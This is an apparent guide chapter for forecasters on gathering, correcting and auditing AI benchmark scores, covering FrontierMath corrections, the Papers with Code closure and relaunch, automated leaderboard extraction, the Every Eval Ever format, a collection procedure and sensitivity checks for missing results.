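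In January 2026 Epoch AI also fixed two Tier 4 problems. The first had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and found that five OpenAI entries had been right. The second problem was itself wrong, and Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. One problem was worth about two points, as much as many of the differences between leading models. Saved answers make grading errors much cheaper and simpler to correct, since nobody has to run the model again.

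The new version's Tier 4 appears to have few errors left. GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on the 41 private problems. A score that high is evidence about the benchmark as well as the model, because it means that at most about one of the listed answers is wrong, unless the model had somehow learned the answer key.

### Three withdrawn proofs

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model that it had asked to try about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a correction in October 2026 reduced the total to 719 after three manuscripts were withdrawn. All three were among those without proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

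This lowered the count by 0.4%, which makes no practical difference to an estimate of AI's mathematical ability, but it shows where remaining errors are likely to be. A forecaster who wants a cautious count can use only the results with Lean proofs, which are correct even if others turn out to be wrong.

### Errors that nobody corrects

How often people correct a field's papers depends on how hard they look for errors, so the correction rate alone doesn't show how reliable the field is. Suppose that 30% of papers, famous and obscure alike, contain a serious error. If readers catch 80% of the errors in famous papers and 5% of those in obscure ones, they will correct 24% of the famous papers and 1.5% of the obscure ones. The correction rate will be 16 times higher for famous papers, even though both groups had the same error rate.

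After the corrections, the famous papers are more reliable than the obscure ones. Among papers that were not corrected, 8% of the famous ones contain an error, compared with 29% of the obscure ones. A lack of corrections is therefore reassuring only if people have looked for errors.

The MIT and Chinchilla cases fit this pattern. MIT said it acted partly because the preprint was so prominent. It might never have made a public statement about a paper nobody was citing. Besiroglu and colleagues chose a paper whose advice had informed the training of Google's Gemini models, and they could check it only because its chart preserved the data in enough detail. Many similar papers can't be checked this way. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that authors often leave out details needed to replicate their conclusions, and that small fitting choices can change the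 result.

Two independent reviews of a benchmark can give a rough idea of how many errors remain. If one reviewer finds 30 errors, another finds 40, and 20 of these are the same, the second reviewer has caught two-thirds of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer caught two-thirds of all errors, there are about 60. The reviewers have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. This is usually an underestimate, because an error that one reviewer misses is often hard for the other to see too.

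A published correction reaches only some of the people who rely on the original. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in a citation database. Of those, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, though some of these citations may have been discussing the retraction itself. The study also estimates that a large collection of scientific papers contains about 12,000 retracted ones. In a sample of 145 of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction in the collection. A forecaster who asks a language model for evidence should therefore open the current arXiv page of any preprint the model cites, since its training data may have included the result but not the correction.

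## Papers with Code and the systematic collection of results

Checking a number against its source is practical for one paper but slow for a trend that uses hundreds of scores. Many researchers therefore relied on Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and collected their test scores into leaderboards. It closed in July 2025. Several projects now offer parts of the service, but forecasters have to collect any missing scores directly.

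### How the site organised results

Each leaderboard on the site covered one combination of task, dataset and metric. For example, one ranked models on image classification, using the ImageNet set of labelled photographs and top-1 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. The paper that introduced the image model EfficientNet-B7 reports a top-1 accuracy of 84.4%. It also reports 97.1% for top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of the model's five best guesses is right. The top-5 score belongs on a separate leaderboard, and entering it on the top-1 leaderboard would have created a false record.

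Such mistakes were possible because members of the public entered most of the data. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, warned that entering results by hand was laborious and led people to omit or misreport them. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) describes a paper that used four datasets but appeared on the site under only one. Zhao and colleagues found that the site consistently showed where each model came from but had no standard channel for submitting a model to a leaderboard.

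A missing entry can distort the timing of progress as well as its size. Suppose the best score on a task was 80% in January, 84% in June and 85% in December. If nobody entered the June result, the leaderboard would show no progress for eleven months and then a jump of five points.

### The closure and the new site

Meta acquired Papers with Code and later stopped maintaining it. Coursera, citing a blog post by Stojnic, puts the site's size at more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. These figures probably date from the site's early years, because the data Kardas and colleagues took from it by 2020 already covered 2,295 leaderboards.

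The data is still available under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code API Reference* (2026), the last public snapshot is on GitHub, with separate files for papers, methods, datasets and evaluations. Nobody updates the snapshot now, so it is useless for current models, but it is good evidence of what the site listed in mid-2025 because nobody can have revised it since.

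In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, launched a new version of Papers with Code. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at launch Rogge was checking the results himself. A week later, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reported that the site had about 3,000 results. The new site accepts blog posts and GitHub repositories as well as papers, so it can cover models such as DeepSeek-V4 that have no paper on arXiv. A leaderboard can also show several metrics, such as the accuracy and speed of a speech recognition model.

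Rogge began with prominent papers that he knew had top results. This is a sensible way to list the best models quickly, but it makes the early collection a poor sample of the field and unsuitable for estimating how good a typical model is.

### How software extracts scores from papers

AxCell, a system built by Kardas and colleagues, worked mainly from papers' LaTeX source files, because software often garbles tables when reading PDFs. It first sorted the tables into main results, comparisons of variants of the paper's own method, and irrelevant ones. It then labelled each cell as a dataset, a metric, a model or something else, using passages in the paper that mentioned the cell's contents. For each number, it used the row, column, caption and text to calculate the most probable leaderboard from a fixed list. Finally, it discarded weak matches and kept only the paper's best score for each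 leaderboard.

Researchers measure such systems by precision, the share of extracted records that are right, and recall, the share of the real records that the system finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the site's leaderboards, AxCell had a precision of 37.4% and a recall of 23.2%, for an F1 of 28.7%. On a smaller dataset, its F1 was 25.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system. That F1 rose to 61.9% when the score didn't have to be correct, so much of the difficulty was in matching the right score to the right test. Papers with Code used AxCell to suggest entries, which people then reviewed.

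Language models, which can read a whole paper at once, have made extraction much better. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025), an overview of the field, reports that F1 is typically over 80% for identifying the task, dataset and metric, and about 70% for extracting scores with GPT-4. It also shows how much reported accuracy can depend on the averaging method. In one experiment, recall was 47.5% when averaged over papers but 34.9% when calculated over all records together, because papers with many results then counted for more.

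Most of these systems looked only for each paper's best scores. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) recorded by hand all 3,568 results in the text and tables of 43 papers. An earlier dataset covering the same papers had 295, about 8% as many. The additional results are mostly baselines (older methods included for comparison) and variants of the new method. A forecaster who follows only the best scores can ignore many of them, but they are needed to measure how much a new method improves on an old one under the same conditions.

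Extracting all of these results is harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested, had an F1 of 93% for the numbers alone but only 49% for complete records, even with a list of the possible tasks, datasets and metrics. Without the list, the best model was o4-mini, at 30%. A record in this test had six fields, and one wrong field made the whole record wrong. If a model gets each field right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9^6).

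Those models are from 2025. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (November 2026) describes a newer system that rejects doubtful results. On ten papers, it had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 63.9%. Most of the missing results were probably removed by an overly strict check that they were comparable with the rest of the leaderboard. The system found 96.1% of the datasets before this check and 62.1% after it.

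| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell, with a fixed list of leaderboards | 37.4% | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a list of names | 46.6% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| o4-mini, without a list | 37.2% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| Graph machine learning system | 99.2% | 63.9% | 78% |

The last F1 is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The systems extracted different fields from different papers, so the table is only a rough measure of progress in extraction. The graph machine learning figures also come from a very small sample and exclude rows already known to be incompatible.

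Research on medical trials has found similar results. *EviSearch* (2026) reports that a language model was 89% accurate when it extracted 133 pieces of information from each prostate cancer trial in a single pass. The model didn't cite a page or a quotation for any of them, so anyone checking the values would have to find each one in the paper. Asking a model for both is easy and makes checking much faster.

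*Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang et al., 2025) estimates that its automatic system cut the effort of surveying papers and extracting data by more than 93%. But a precision of 99.2% still means about 8 errors in 1,000 records, and a chart of the best scores tends to include the errors that inflate scores the most. Recording top-5 accuracy as top-1, for example, can make an ordinary result look like a breakthrough. A person should therefore check every record-setting score against its source, even if there is no time to check anything else.

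### Shared formats for results

A correctly copied score can still mislead if the test conditions are missing. Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 65B, for example, has reported scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, explain that the two scores came from different testing software. A table with columns only for task, dataset, metric and score would omit that difference.

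Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for test results, run by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the metric means. It can also include the model's individual answers. The metric's definition matters because it can change the score. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total loss gives Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.47 when divided by the number of tokens and 8.79 when divided by the number of words.

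The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports that the database has grown to around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. The database keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records.

One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows how a few extra details can help readers interpret a score. Arcadia Impact tested the model grok-2-1212 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, using version 0.3.87 of the testing software Inspect. The recorded accuracy, 0.0384615..., is exactly 1/26, so the number of questions must be a multiple of 26, which a score rounded to 4% would not have revealed. GAIA's public validation set has 165 questions, 26 of them at the hardest level. The model therefore probably answered one of the 26 hardest questions correctly, although the record is labelled only "GAIA". Someone who compared this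 score with another model's score on the whole set would greatly underestimate grok-2-1212.

Individual answers can also reveal errors in published scores. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some published tests, they found that the Pythia models' official answers to one reasoning test were blank. The models had scored zero because of a technical fault, and they got some questions right when the researchers reran the test.

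Even a good format can't supply details that nobody recorded. The service or software that ran the model is unknown for 98% of the results in the database. With the 31 source formats weighted equally, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Every Eval Ever is right to leave such fields empty instead of assuming a default value, because a reader couldn't tell an assumed value from a real one.

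The papers that introduce benchmarks often omit details too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored twelve of them from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

Hugging Face introduced a simpler system, Community Evals, in February 2026. A small file in the model's repository holds each score, and the benchmark's page collects the scores into a leaderboard. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), anyone can submit a score for any model through a pull request. Programs can download the leaderboards. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists a field for whether someone has independently verified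 the result.

The system has two weaknesses for forecasters. A model's authors can close a pull request or hide a result, so unflattering scores may be harder to find. The test date is also optional, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that the system uses the commit date if none is given. A score from 2024 uploaded without a date in 2026 will look like a 2026 result.

### A procedure for collecting scores

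Someone collecting results for a forecast can avoid many of these problems by working in a fixed order:

1. *Fix the question and the inclusion rule.* Do this before looking at the scores. A usable rule might be "the best score on the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks by a model on public sale, with one attempt per task and no web access". A collector who writes the rule afterwards can, even without meaning to, choose the trend as well.
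2. *Search several types of source.* These should include papers, system cards, leaderboards, code repositories and the benchmark's own website. Note the date and wording of each search, including those that found nothing.
3. *Save a dated copy of every page.* Store a checksum with it, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. *Record each score with its conditions.* Write "unknown" where the source doesn't give a detail.
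5. *Remove duplicates but keep conflicts.* A score that appears in a system card, a news article and a leaderboard is one measurement. Two different scores for the same model may be two real tests.
6. *Have a second person code a sample.* They should work from the saved pages without seeing the first person's entries.
7. *Log every change.* Give the date and the reason, and include changes to definitions.
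8. *Keep superseded values.* Mark the old score as replaced and link it to the new one.

Duplicates are hard to spot when sources use different names for the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model appearing as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". A collector needs a list of such variants, but should merge them only when they refer to the same version. The version called "gpt-4" may change from one month to the next, so it may not match "gpt-4-0613", which is fixed.

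The EvalEval Coalition has automated part of this work. Before its software sends a score to Hugging Face, it checks for existing scores for the same model, dataset and task. It marks an identical score as already present and a different one as a conflict. A person has to approve the remaining scores before the software submits any.

For the double coding, simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

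kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people record whether the developer or an outsider ran each of 100 tests, and they agree on 95. If both chose "developer" 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

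For MetaLead, two people independently labelled the results in five papers as baselines, new methods or variants, and reached a kappa of 0.91. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote the instructions and reached 0.94 on five more papers. One person then labelled the remaining papers. Disagreements are useful even when kappa is high, because they usually show where the instructions are unclear.

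Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows why a log should cover definitions. In June 2024 Epoch AI redefined the confidence labels in its model database as 90% ranges, and in May 2025 it clarified which models count as frontier models. Someone comparing copies of the database from before and after these dates could mistake the effects of a new definition for a change in the models.

### A complete record

The table below applies the procedure to the 25.2% that OpenAI announced for o3 on FrontierMath.

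| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 25.2%, or about 45 of 180 problems |
| Exact model version | o3 as of December 2024, which differs from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 |
| Test date | Unknown, no later than 20 December 2024 |
| First published | 20 December 2024 |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, the developer |
| Scaffold | Unknown |
| Attempts per problem | Unknown |
| Compute | High, amount unknown |
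| Benchmark version | FrontierMath, November 2024 |
| Source | OpenAI's launch announcement, as reported by The Decoder |
| Archived copy | The collector's file name, checksum and date of saving |
| Later corrections | Second version of FrontierMath, June 2026. No corrected score known |
| Related record | Released o3, tested by Epoch AI on 290 problems, about 10%, published 18 April 2025 |

The 10% result has its own record because it comes from a different model and a different test. Treating it as a correction and overwriting the 25.2% would have erased the best evidence of what OpenAI could do in December 2024. Entering "1" for the unknown number of attempts would have made the two results look more comparable than they are.

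The published totals aren't enough to adjust the old score for the correction to the benchmark, because they don't show how many of OpenAI's 180 problems had errors or how o3 answered those problems. OpenAI could regrade the answers if it kept them, but outsiders can't repeat the test because they never had access to that version of the model.

### Which results are missing

Even a perfect procedure collects only what people chose to publish. Reuel and colleagues combined Every Eval Ever with information about benchmarks and models, and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Several organisations reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. These cases are few, and people may be more likely to retest a score that looks doubtful, so we can't conclude that half of all scores are wrong.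 Still, a single reported score deserves wider error bars than its source usually gives.

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Benchmark scores often fit this description, because a developer has more reason to publish a good score than a bad one. A more thorough search can find scores published in obscure places, but not scores the developer never released. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Forecasts about agents therefore depend more on which scores developers choose to publish.

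Well-documented models are also easier to find and more likely to meet the inclusion rule. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their data overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. In Every Eval Ever, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. A collector who searches only in English, for example, will miss many results from Chinese developers and could conclude that those developers are further behind than they are.

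Requiring complete records can make this bias worse. In the data from Reuel and colleagues, 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records included none of these settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6% on average. Dropping every incomplete record would leave very little data, most of it from outside testers, who often test different models from those developers are promoting. It is usually better to keep incomplete records and check whether the conclusion changes without them.

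Today's page may also differ from what readers saw on an earlier date. Suppose someone in 2027 wants to test whether a forecasting method would have worked in May 2026. For GPT-5.5 Pro on FrontierMath's Tier 4, they should use the 39.6% that was public then, although the corrected 78% is a better measure of the model. The corrected score would give the method information that no forecaster had at the time and make the method look better than it was.

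For preprints, arXiv's numbered versions largely solve this problem. But company pages often have no public history, and leaderboards can drop models without notice, as Arena did. The collector's own saved copies may then be the only evidence of what a page used to show, so there is good reason to save them before they seem necessary.

### Checking how much missing scores matter

A sensitivity check repeats a calculation under different assumptions about the missing values. Suppose that developers released 20 models in each of two years. They published scores for 18 of the first year's models, with an average of 50%, and for 14 of the second year's, with an average of 70%. The average for all 20 models in a year is

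(number published × their average + number missing × assumed average) / 20

| Assumption about the missing scores | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average as the published scores | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 20 points below the published average | 48% | 64% | 16 points |
| 40 points below the published average | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| Most unfavourable: all 100% in year 1, all 0% in year 2 | 55% | 49% | −6 points |
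| Most favourable: all 0% in year 1, all 100% in year 2 | 45% | 79% | 34 points |

The last two rows show the limits of what is possible, which are too far apart to be much use here. It is more informative to ask how low the missing scores would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If the first year's average was 50%, the six missing models in the second year would need to average about 3% to cancel the whole gain. That is very unlikely unless something went badly wrong with those models, so the collector can be confident that models improved. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and 12 to 20 points is a better summary than 20.

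Missing low scores don't affect a trend in the best score, but a missing high score can distort it. If the best published scores were 62% in the first year and 85% in the second, the gain appears to be 23 points. But if an untested model from the first year would have scored 75%, the gain was only 10 points. The collector should therefore look for strong older models that nobody tested and run the benchmark on any that are still available.

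Where that is impossible, the collector can use a statistical index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict a missing score from the model's results on other benchmarks. This assumes that the score is missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model did. If developers tend to withhold disappointing scores, the predictions will be too high, and the collector should repeat the calculation with lower values.
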